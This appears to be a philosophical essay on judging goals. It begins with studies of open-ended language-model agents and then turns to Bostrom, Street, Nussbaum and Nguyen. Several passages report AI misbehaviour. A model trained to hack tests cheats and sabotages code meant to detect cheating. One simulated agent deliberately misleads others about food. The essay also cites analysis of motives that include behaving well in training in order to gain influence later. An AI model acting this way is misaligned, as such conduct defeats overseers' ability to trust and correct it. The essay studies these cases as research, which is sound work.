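In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) asked what a capable machine does when nobody gives it a task or a reward, not even one for novelty. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, control a simulated body on an island. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, including a very tall one called the Spire. The agent read descriptions of its surroundings and typed commands to walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. The researchers ran thirteen agents for thirty hours, each alone on its own copy of the island.

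Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic request to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and gave the agent a fresh session. The agent kept only its files, including a diary of events and a file of things it had learned.

All thirteen agents started in the same situation, but they spent their time differently. Eight climbed the Spire. Agent 12 never got onto a platform. It drew on the ground with the cubes for twenty-five sessions in a row. Each time, it looked through a list of its earlier pictures and chose something that wasn't on it, such as an anchor or a butterfly. Agent 9 spelled its name, mounted the ring as a basketball hoop, and rolled the rock at blocks it had set up as bowling pins.

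The agents also set themselves challenges that served no further purpose. Agent 1 built a monument with eight cubes around it, then hopped from cube to cube around the monument, with a rule that it must not touch the ground. Agent 13 set out to put a cube on all eleven platforms in one session. A few projects began with accidents. When agent 9 threw the ring too hard and lost it in the sea, it built a heart as a memorial.

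The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful. They gave each agent an hour on a fresh island for each of four tasks, and did the same with thirteen new copies that had never been there. The first task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. Twelve cubes are enough for only two, but throwing the rock hard produces more. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the new ones. The second task was to get objects onto the Spire. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto it, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. In the third task, the agents had to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform. Three experienced agents and more than half of the new ones failed. The last task was to build the tallest possible tower, and the two groups did about equally well.

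To find out why, Cloos and colleagues edited some of the agents' files. After they deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and did as well as before on the other tasks. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them. Without that note, it built taller towers. Agent 1 had discovered that a block goes much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire.

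The agents learned by trial and error without an assigned goal, and what they learned was useful for goals they hadn't yet received. This is good evidence that they found new means, but weaker evidence that they acquired new goals. The researchers supplied the goals in the tests, and their edits changed only what the agents expected an act to achieve, which is e in the two-number version of Dewey's infant, and left v alone. A closer test would be to delete agent 12's notes about its pictures and see whether it went back to drawing. If it took up something else, its apparent love of drawing may have been little more than following a list of what to do next.

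### What the agents brought with them

The island agents arrived with a file in their workspace that described them as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring. It would hardly be surprising if an agent with those instructions explored.

Cloos and colleagues checked this by running five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of things they did. They also gave the full description to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on another model, Kimi K2.6. These ten agents did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time organising their files or resting. With only five agents in each group, small differences could be due to chance, but the choice of model seems to have mattered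 more than the description.

That points to the models' earlier training. They had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, presumably the source of the bowling, the memorial and the constellations that agent 9 laid out in cubes. Later training had shaped them further, in ways the experimenters couldn't examine. The models were more like the guitarist, who had heard plenty of music before she touched a guitar, than like Dewey's newborn.

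The agents also weren't entirely free to stop, because the automatic message kept prompting them. The researchers introduced the hourly restart because agents became less active in longer sessions and often fell into idle loops. Some effectively stopped anyway by answering each prompt with a single full stop.

Another experiment varied the instructions more systematically. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents have to find food, can reproduce, and can leave written notes for one another. Each population began with twenty agents, and no agent could live longer than 100 time steps. In one version, the instructions gave only the physical rules. Another added minimal guidance, and a third encouraged the agents to be creative and innovative. The averages over five runs of each version were:

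| Instructions | Notes written per agent | Time steps before the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rules only | 2.33 | 1,589.8 |
| Minimal guidance | 5.31 | 1,671.4 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 9.62 | 107.8 |

The agents in the third version wrote a lot, but they seldom looked for food and hardly ever reproduced, so their populations died out around the end of the first generation's lifespan. A few words of encouragement were enough to make them put writing ahead of survival. The agents who received only the physical rules stayed alive and wrote some notes, so they had motives even without the encouragement.

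Removing the motivational instructions therefore made a difference in *TerraLingua*, although removing the description had made no clear difference on the island. The results don't really conflict. *TerraLingua* used a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and these figures measure how much its agents wrote, while the island study compared how many kinds of things its agents did. Together, the studies suggest that a language model already has dispositions that favour some activities over others, and that instructions can strengthen or override them. Neither study shows a goal arising in an agent that had no such dispositions beforehand.

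### Reward, intention and worth

A machine may end up with a goal that differs from the reward it trained on and from what its designer wanted. Whether the goal is good is a separate question from whether it matches either of these.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues showed how a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program became good at getting it. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

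The designers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But in training, running to the end had always earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't favour one goal over the other. When they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the program became much less likely to ignore it and run to the end. Researchers call this mistake goal misgeneralisation, because the program keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for something the designers didn't intend.

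Rohin Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind published a similar example that year. Their program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it moved alongside an expert that did this. It learned to follow the expert. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and lost points.

These were small programs in simple games. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a large language model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarding it for passing such tests in tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit early with the signal that normally means success. The model learned to cheat, which earned the reward without doing what a designer would want from a programmer.

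It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The model seems to have learned different things from the same rewarded act, depending on what the act meant in context.

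A machine can also reject its own good score. Agent 10 on the island wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported succeeding in all fifty rounds in 2.4 seconds. A block thrown at the speed it used takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come back down. The agent noticed this, worked out that it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again as soon as it let go, cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules. At that moment it was evidently trying to juggle rather than to get a high number. But nothing depended on the result, and one episode doesn't show how the agent would behave when a large reward was at stake.

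A machine can pursue exactly what its designer wanted and still have a bad goal. Suppose someone rewards a program for making people cry, because he enjoys hearing about it, and the program learns to do so. The learned goal matches both the reward and the designer's intention, and people suffer. If the program had misgeneralised and learned to make people laugh, its goal would have matched neither, but it would have done less harm. Similarly, a program built to count blades of grass might match its designer's intention perfectly, whether or not counting grass is worth doing.

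Language models sometimes do things that would be wrong if a person did them, without any reward or instruction for that particular act. One agent in *TerraLingua* left a note warning others that there was little food in the south. It recorded privately that it meant to mislead them and keep the way clear for itself. Such deception was rare, and the agents shared food much more often. The designers had given them a world with scarce food and let them decide how to live in it, so the note didn't go against any assigned goal. To criticise it, we need a standard from outside the agent's instructions.

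### One behaviour, several motives

The agent in the coin game probably had one of two goals, and the researchers could tell which by moving the coin. A large model's goals are much harder to identify. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, explain why in their December 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

They picture a trained system as containing many patterns of thought, each of which pushes it towards some kinds of behaviour. Training strengthens a pattern when the behaviour it produces gets selected. It acts on the motive only through the behaviour, so it can't choose between motives that lead to the same behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could all do well:

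- The system may want the reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- It may want something quite different in the long run, and behave well during training so that it will have influence later.
- It may have a jumble of narrower drives that happen to add up to the behaviour that training rewards.

A music teacher who praises regular practice has the same problem. Her pupils may all practise, but one wants praise, another is waiting to be good enough to leave for a better teacher, and a third likes scales and hates disappointing people. She could stop praising them and see who carries on, which is in effect a devaluation test. But the test may not reveal the second pupil's goal, because he still needs her lessons, and a pupil who realises that he is being tested can practise until the test is over.

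Behaviour during training still rules out many motives, since a system that wanted only to lose would do badly in training. Choosing among the rest requires judging which are likely to develop, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider which motives a system is likely to start with and which are easiest for it to learn. The island results suggest why this matters, since models given the same description and automatic messages behaved very differently.

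### Can an intelligent machine have any goal?

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a more capable machine would not necessarily reject a foolish goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He sees no contradiction in a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, a goal much like that of Rawls's man in the park.

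Bostrom's thesis resembles Hume's view that reason doesn't set our ends, but Bostrom thinks it could hold even if Hume was wrong. Perhaps a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, but a machine could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals training is likely to produce. In practice, ability and goals may be linked, because a language model gets much of its ability and many of its dispositions from the same human writing. When Cloos and colleagues compared three Claude models over ten hours each, the most capable scored about five times as high on their measures of play as the least capable. The judge was another Claude model, which is a reason for some caution. The GPT-5.5 agents also ran on a very capable model but did much less with the island, so ability alone doesn't seem to determine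 what a machine does with its time.

The main objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a truly intelligent being could think about its goals and would give up the ones that aren't worth having. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a version of this objection, arguing that people who warn about superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two ways. When these people say that machines will surpass us, they mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on what to pursue, but when they say that such a machine could have any goal, they mean only skill in choosing means.

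They are right that the two should be kept apart. But a machine could reflect on its goals and still keep them. If it judges whether counting sand is worthwhile by its existing goal, which is counting sand, it will conclude that it is. Rawls's man is presumably clever enough to ask whether he should be counting grass, and he goes on counting. The objection works only if there is some standard that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover, and if discovering it would change what that mind wants.

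## Does the way a goal arose count for or against it?

People often judge a goal by how it arose. They say, as a criticism, that a woman plays the guitar only because she was bored one afternoon, or that a man wants to be a doctor only because his father was one. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to treat the origin of a belief or goal as settling whether it is true or good. Medicine is no less worth practising because a son took it up to please his father. People can also make this mistake in a goal's favour, by insisting that it must be good because they chose it freely.

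Yet origins do sometimes matter. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may be right, but it would also read 20 in a snowstorm, so its reading is no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees. Someone who finds out that it is stuck learns nothing about the room's temperature and only loses the evidence she thought she had.

The fact that someone wants a thing can likewise be evidence that it is worth wanting, depending on how she came to want it. Suppose half the goals a person might pick up are worth having. Suppose also that her way of acquiring goals leaves her with 60 per cent of the worthwhile ones she meets and 20 per cent of the worthless ones. The chance that a goal she acquired this way is worth having is then

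(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Suppose half the goals a person could acquire are worthwhile. If the process leaves her with 60 per cent of the worthwhile goals and 60 per cent of the worthless ones, the chance that a goal she ends up with is worthwhile is still 0.5, so the goal's origin counts neither for nor against it. The origin counts against the goal only if the process favours worthless goals, as advertising for slot machines perhaps does. If it leaves her with 60 per cent of the worthless goals and 20 per cent of the worthwhile ones, the chance falls to 0.25.

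### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so by this measure he loses nothing if someone keeps them from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, and it is hard to see how his indifference could justify his going without. Elster gives the name "adaptive preferences" to wants that adjust in this way to what a person can get.

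The fox changes his mind without deciding to. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this adjustment happens without the person's awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He distinguished it from deliberately training one's own character and from learning by experience. What people learn from experience tends to last, whereas adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do. For example, someone may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving to it. Elster was readier to trust a want if the person was free to act on it or not. The guitarist passes this test because she could have kept the guitar or given it back.

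The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, objects that Elster condemns too much. Children who want to fly like birds drop the idea after a while. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and short people who dream of basketball stardom usually settle for something else. Like the fox, they all stopped wanting what they couldn't have, and most are probably better off for it. A serf who has stopped wanting political equality also resembles the fox, but Nussbaum thinks his change of heart is a loss, because people have a right to political equality but not to an operatic career. To tell the cases apart, Elster needs a theory of justice and of the central goods of human life, which he can't get from the history of a want.

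### People who knew no other way

Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When someone asked what had changed most, they immediately said, "We are cleaner now."

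The fox gave up something it had wanted, whereas these women had never known anything else. The economist Amartya Sen, whose work Nussbaum draws on, counts this lifelong habituation as adaptation too. He cites a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Anyone who used these reports to decide where to send doctors would have neglected the widows.

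Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest this or object when her husband spent his wages on himself. Nussbaum argues that when a society chooses its basic principles, it shouldn't treat this kind of acceptance as a reason to leave things as they are.

Critics ask, with some justification, what entitles her to tell women like Jayamma what to want. Jayamma may have judged correctly that complaining wouldn't help. A person can make the best of bad options without changing what she would choose if she had better ones, and an outsider can easily mistake her prudence for resignation. Even if Jayamma did adjust her wants, that may have spared her years of useless anger.

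Nussbaum replies that she wants to give people opportunities, which they may decline. A woman with the right to vote can still stay at home on polling day. Nussbaum adds that people under an unjust system sometimes make the same diagnosis themselves. Writing in a British prison, Jawaharlal Nehru said that Indians had developed the mentality of a good country-house servant, as part of his case for independence.

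She also gives weight to what people want after a change. The women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back. By then they had lived both ways, and keeping flies off food protects people's health whatever they have been taught about flies. Both points count against the objection that the programme merely replaced one outside influence with another by teaching the women to value being clean.

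Nussbaum is writing about which wants should shape a country's constitution. A want can be a poor basis for a constitution without being bad for the person who has it. Part of her argument also applies to other goals, namely that someone's contentment is weak evidence about their situation if they would have been content in almost any.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to go closer, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. People almost everywhere think that their own survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

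According to Street, people inherit simpler tendencies than considered judgements, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young. They can think about these tendencies and reject some of them. But if people had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs, their considered judgements would presumably be different too. Street admits that the details are speculative.

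She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or worth doing regardless of what anyone values or would value on reflection. She asks whether these independent truths had anything to do with how selection shaped our values, and argues that either answer raises a serious problem for realism.

Suppose the realist says that natural selection shaped our values independently of any truths about what is valuable. Then our values could match those truths only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. The realist may answer that people can reason about their values and correct them. Street replies that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection has also influenced.

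The realist might say instead that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp what was truly good. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival explanation is better. On the rival account, a value judgement prompts a useful response to a situation, much as a reflex makes someone pull their hand away from a hot surface. A parent who thinks she should feed her child will feed it, which makes the child more likely to survive whether or not the thought is true. This explanation doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is hard to say how overlooking one of the realist's truths would harm someone in the way that overlooking a fire could. Finally, it explains values that many people reject, such as favouring members of one's own group over outsiders.

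Perhaps the ability to see what is good is a by-product of some other ability. People can do astrophysics, though nobody thinks our ancestors survived because they could. Street answers that this ability extends a simpler one, the ability to find out about their surroundings, which was useful. If the ability to grasp independent values extends a simpler ability to grasp such values, the realist has to explain where the simpler one came from. If it doesn't extend anything, it arose by a fluke, which Street finds about as likely as an eye developing by accident.

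Street concludes that realism is false and that what is good depends in some way on what we value, not that our values are worthless. On her view, selection can't have led us away from an independent truth, because there isn't one. So even if her argument works, an evolved origin counts against our goals only if their worth is independent of us.

### The realist's reply

Some realists, such as Artiga (2015) in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defend the claim that evolution tracked the truth. Skarsaune (2011) offers a stronger reply in *Darwin and moral realism*, which grants Street that truth played no part in selection. Skarsaune takes a single claim about value and argues that the realist can escape Street's dilemma whether the claim is true or false.

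One example is the claim that pain is usually bad for whoever feels it. Selection favoured animals that disliked pain, because pain usually comes with injury, and their human descendants call pain bad. If the claim is true, selection has given people a true belief about value, although none of their ancestors had to detect its truth. If it is false, people are badly mistaken about value, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune thinks that either way, evolution gives realists no new reason to worry about how anyone could know what is good.

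Street could answer that the comforting half of this argument assumes that pain is bad, one of the judgements under suspicion. But we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response along these lines. If Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for acting, it also defeats realism about reasons for believing, and few people want to say what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes.

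Street also replies that pain may be bad only because people mind it. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If another drug made a patient enjoy the sensation, it would be odd to insist that he still had a reason to stop it. This reply weakens the example of pain, though a realist could try another example.

I don't think the dilemma would help anyone choose between goals, even if the realist had no reply. Street traces love for one's children and hostility to outsiders to the same process, so if that process discredits the hostility, it discredits the love too. Anyone who wants to keep only one of them needs a further reason.

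### When a score takes over

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who had looked forward to a long European holiday with two old friends. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily total. Nguyen doubts that the friends ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

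Nguyen calls this value capture. A person has values that are rich or still taking shape, she encounters a simpler version of them in her environment, often a number, and the simpler version comes to dominate her decisions. This happened to many American law students after a magazine began to rank law schools. According to research that Nguyen cites, applicants used to learn about schools' different missions and ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings began, most seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school they could.

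Nguyen doesn't object to people getting their values from others. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he later found his own reasons for loving it, whereas a captured person keeps the value exactly as she found it. She is captured whether she was brainwashed or agreed to it, because agreeing to a ready-made value is like accepting a phone's licence terms, which nobody can adjust clause by clause. Someone who uses a score for a while and then checks whether it is helping is not captured.

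Institutions need scores that people who have never met can apply in the same way everywhere, so a score is likely to fit a person badly. Nguyen gives the example of the hide, an old English measure of land defined as enough to support a family. Only local people could say how much land that was in a given valley. Anyone can measure an acre, but an acre might be fertile or barren. Even people who set their own targets can run into this problem. In a slightly fictionalised case from Nguyen's university, humanities staff agreed to push for more posts and a more diverse faculty. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but they had no way to track it.

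Suppose the guitarist uses an app that counts how many days in a row she has practised. A year later she plays the same easy exercise just before midnight to keep the count going, and she hasn't learned a new piece in months. The origin of her new goal is evidence against it, because we know the count doesn't measure what she learns, but it isn't proof. Another beginner might need the count to get through the dull early months, and Nguyen accepts that capture is sometimes worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

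### Three conditions

These cases suggest that a goal's origin might count against it in three situations: the process would have produced the goal whether or not it was good, the holder would drop the goal if she learned how it arose, or she never tried an alternative.

If a goal came from a process unaffected by whether the goal was good, its origin gives us no reason to trust it, but doesn't show that it is bad. Imagine a village where adults teach children whatever their own parents taught them. They happen to teach kindness to strangers, but they would have taught feuding just as faithfully. A child's wish to be kind is then no evidence that kindness is good, though it isn't evidence against kindness either. It also matters which process we look at. Natural selection may have shaped what people enjoy without regard to its worth, but the guitarist kept the guitar and gave up the recorder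 because she enjoyed only the guitar. To judge her goal against its rivals, we should look at how she chose between them.

A more personal test, it seems, is whether someone would drop a goal on learning its history. Street uses Kant's phrase "bidding from the outside" for influences like natural selection, and thinks that reflective people must change something when they become aware of one. But people can drop good goals and keep bad ones. A surgeon who learns that she chose medicine to impress a father she now despises might resign in disgust, although she loves the work and does it well. The man who likes making others suffer might learn that this began with an accidental shove, and not care. The test works best when someone has a goal because of a false belief about its history, since correcting the belief then removes her reason for the goal. Even so, it is better to tell her the history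 and see what she does than to ask her to predict it, because the choice-blindness experiments give little reason to trust people's accounts of why they want things.

The evidence of the village women's contentment was weaker because they had no alternatives to compare their lives with. But people can reject cruelty without trying it, and nobody can spend the same twenty years both raising a child and childless. Someone who tries an alternative may also give it up too early, as March warned, because beginners are bad at most things. So never having tried anything else counts against a person's goal mainly when trying would have been easy and informative. She can also learn something about the alternatives from other people's experience.

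### Two guitar players

Ines and Ruth both want to play the guitar well, for its own sake, and both practise for an hour a day. Ines spent two years trying different activities. She ran until her knees hurt, sang in a choir she found dull, and played chess fairly well without caring whether she won. She kept coming back to the guitar. Ruth went to a teacher who needed the money. He told her she had a rare gift, brought friends to applaud her, and talked her out of joining a choir by claiming that singing would spoil her ear.

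Ruth's teacher would have done the same with the accordion if he had taught it, so her wanting to play the guitar is no evidence that playing suits her. She has also tried nothing else. Ines's wanting to play is evidence that it suits her, because she would probably have dropped the guitar, as she dropped running, if it hadn't suited her. In terms of the earlier figures, Ines is at 0.75 and Ruth is still at 0.5. Ines therefore has a reason for confidence that Ruth lacks, but this doesn't make playing the guitar a better goal for Ines than for Ruth.

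Suppose Ruth finds out. If she wanted to play mainly because she believed in her gift, she may stop, and her goal will have failed the test of learning its history. If she still wants to play, she can do as Ines did and join the choir for a term, take a few lessons from someone with no reason to flatter her, and see whether she misses the guitar when she leaves it alone. If she comes back to it, she has evidence of her own, and how she started matters much less. Her teacher still wronged her, but that doesn't count against her goal of playing the guitar.

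Ines's history has limits too, because her trials could show her what she enjoys and keeps returning to, but not whether those things are good. A man might spend the same two years on chess, gardening and tormenting his junior colleagues, and like the tormenting best. He has tried alternatives, he would have dropped it if it had bored him, and he knows exactly how he came to enjoy it and doesn't mind. His history is good evidence that the goal suits him, but the goal still harms his colleagues.

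## Can a goal be judged by what its holder already wants?

Ines's two years of trying things gave her evidence that the guitar suits her, but she may still wonder whether playing it is a good thing to want. She might say it is, because it makes her calmer. Someone can then ask why being calm is good. If she answers that calm people do better work, they can ask the same question about the work. Each standard she offers seems to be another goal, which needs a standard too.

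Hume's man, asked why he exercised, could end his chain of reasons at something he simply wanted. It's less clear that a chain of standards can end there, since people can want bad things. But it has to end somewhere if anyone is to judge a goal at all. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, notes that Aristotle thought people who let such a series run on forever abolish the good and make intelligent action impossible.

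The chain of reasons for a goal might end with what the holder already wants, with what it is like to pursue the goal, or with something that depends on neither. Ending it with the holder's wants assumes the least, because nearly everyone with a goal has other wants to compare it with, and nobody has to explain what a value independent of all wants would be. The comparison can be a quick check that the goal helps satisfy those other wants, or go as far as asking what the person would want if she knew everything.

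### Is it useful?

A goal is useful if pursuing it helps its holder reach her other goals. Playing the guitar well is useful to a woman who also wants to make friends or earn a little money. Cruelty can be useful too, for example to a gang leader who needs people to fear him. The test doesn't work for the man who counts blades of grass, because his other activities serve the counting, which serves no other goal.

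If a goal is good only because it serves a further goal, its worth depends on the worth of that further goal. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) gives the example of a would-be murderer, who can't create a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill that person. Raz agrees that if this man fails to buy the poison, he is irrational in the same way as someone who neglects the means to a worthy end. But the fault is in how he pursues his goal, and correcting it would make matters worse.

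Raz also thinks people have reasons to do useful things whether or not they want the result. He imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She feeds the child when its crying disturbs her, or to avoid prosecution. Raz thinks she has a reason to feed it even when she has neither motive, and so a reason to buy food. The example shows that someone who judges everything by the holder's wants must say Annabel's only reasons to feed the child are that she wants quiet and wants to avoid prosecution. It doesn't prove that view wrong, because Raz assumes from the start that some things are worth doing whatever a person wants.

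### Three trades and a loss

A person's wants can also fail to fit together. Suppose a woman prefers an acoustic guitar to a banjo, a banjo to a cello, and a cello to an acoustic guitar. She cares enough about each difference to pay £1 for the better instrument. She has the guitar and £10, and a dealer offers her three trades in a row:

| | She holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Guitar | £10 |
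| After trading the guitar for the cello | Cello | £9 |
| After trading the cello for the banjo | Banjo | £8 |
| After trading the banjo for the guitar | Guitar | £7 |

She liked every trade, but she now has what she began with and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many think it shows that circular preferences are irrational.

She could protect herself by seeing where the trades lead and refusing the first one. But then she keeps the guitar although she would rather have the cello, so she saves her money only by going against one of her own preferences. She would have the same difficulty if the dealer let her choose one of the three instruments as a gift, because she would prefer one of the others to whichever she took.

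She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and consistency gives her no reason to choose one over another. Requiring consistency also rules out very few goals. The man in the park always prefers more counting to less. A man who ranks his evenings by how much other people suffered has a consistent ranking, and Bostrom's sand-counting machine could have one too. The guitarist, who has to choose between practising, seeing friends and getting enough sleep, is more likely than any of them to end up with a circle, because someone who wants only one thing has few chances to be inconsistent.

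### Making a vague goal definite

Many goals are too vague to compare with anything. The philosopher David Wiggins pointed out that when someone wants an interesting holiday, the hard part is often deciding what would count as one. He and fellow philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued that people deliberate about their ends as well as their means, and that much of this deliberation is working out what an end consists in.

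Wiggins thought that Aristotle agreed with him, although Aristotle says that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. On the usual reading, Aristotle meant only that the doctor doesn't question healing while deciding how to do it. The doctor could have asked earlier whether to become a doctor, and can still ask what counts as health. Cammack disagrees with this reading. She argues that if deciding what counts as the end is just another question about means, Aristotle's repeated distinction between ends and means disappears. In her view, Aristotle thought that people deliberate only about what is in their power, and that their ends come from human nature. People can still examine and define those ends by reasoning, but they don't choose them.

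If Aristotle's view, as Cammack reads it, is right, someone who makes a goal more definite is trying to answer a question that her own wants don't settle. The test of best fit in *Rational Deliberation of Ends* is less demanding, because she can apply it using the goals she already has. Her trained sense of the situation helps her notice which of those goals are involved. Richardson (1994) later gave a book-length defense of the idea that people can reason this way about their final goals.

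For the guitarist, "playing well" could mean giving solo recitals, joining a loud band, or accompanying her sister, who sings. She has a full-time job and a neighbour who complains about noise, and she would like to see more of her sister. Only accompanying her sister fits all of this. She now has a goal she can act on and a reason to prefer it to the other versions.

The grass-counter can do the same. He might count only after work, and only on well-trimmed lawns, where he can tell the blades apart. The man who wants to make others suffer can also specify his goal to fit his other wants, which include keeping his job, staying out of prison and having people think well of him. Humiliating junior colleagues behind a closed door fits those wants much better than beating strangers does. The more specific goal is more sensible for him but worse for the people who work under him.

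Judging goals by how well they fit together does sometimes count against cruelty. Suppose the man also loves his daughter, who would be appalled if she knew he was cruel. He could remove the conflict by giving up cruelty, by hiding it better, or by ceasing to care what she thinks. If people should give up whichever goal conflicts with most of their others, most people would have to give up cruelty, because they love many people and want to be trusted. But a man with one daughter and no friends might have to give up caring about his daughter instead.

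### What would she want if she knew enough?

People's wants often rest on ignorance. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. He also imagines that he has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he tried it. In both cases, current wants are a poor guide to what would be good for the person. Hume had already allowed that wants can rest on false beliefs, but someone can lack a desire for pineapple without holding any false belief about it.

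According to full-information theories, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she understood her options completely, including what it would be like to live with each of them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that such a person would have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of these theories by two intuitions, roughly that what is good for someone should be able to motivate her and that she can be mistaken about what is good for her. Loeb thinks no single theory can adequately account for both.

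Three American philosophers developed the idea in different ways. For Richard Brandt, something is good if a person would want it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the information that would affect a particular desire, drawing on current science, other facts that the public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Nobody tells her what she ought to want. A woman who avoids all dogs because one bit her as a child might picture the many harmless dogs in her street until she no longer wanted to avoid them.

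Peter Railton noticed that the things a person would want if she were fully informed might be wrong for her while she is ignorant. If the guitarist knew everything about the guitar, she wouldn't want beginners' lessons, although she needs them now. Railton therefore asked what her fully informed self would want her to want in her actual situation. Philosophers often picture this better-informed self as an adviser.

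By valuing something, David Lewis meant wanting to want it. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), Lewis calls something a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He says this doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

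Information would help the guitarist a great deal, because she would know whether her interest will last and how she will feel about playing in ten years. It may not change what the grass-counter wants at all. Rawls held a theory of this kind, which is why he was willing to say that counting is good for the man. If the man knows exactly what friendship and music are like and still wants only to count, the theory gives no reason to criticize his goal.

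The cruel man is harder to predict. He might lose his taste for cruelty if he vividly pictured what his victims feel. But some torturers already know what hurts and how much, and they may enjoy the vivid detail. Brandt's treatment removes only the wants that a person would lose by vividly picturing the facts, so it might not remove theirs. Lewis might say that cruelty isn't a value because most of us wouldn't value it, but then we would be judging the man's goal by what other people want.

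### Why correct a want at all?

The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that these theories have no good reason to prefer informed wants to actual ones. He compared wants to a watch. Putting in a new battery makes sense because the watch may fail to show the correct time. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, Enoch argued, improving someone's wants makes sense if they are supposed to detect what is good, but if her wants make things good, there is nothing to correct.

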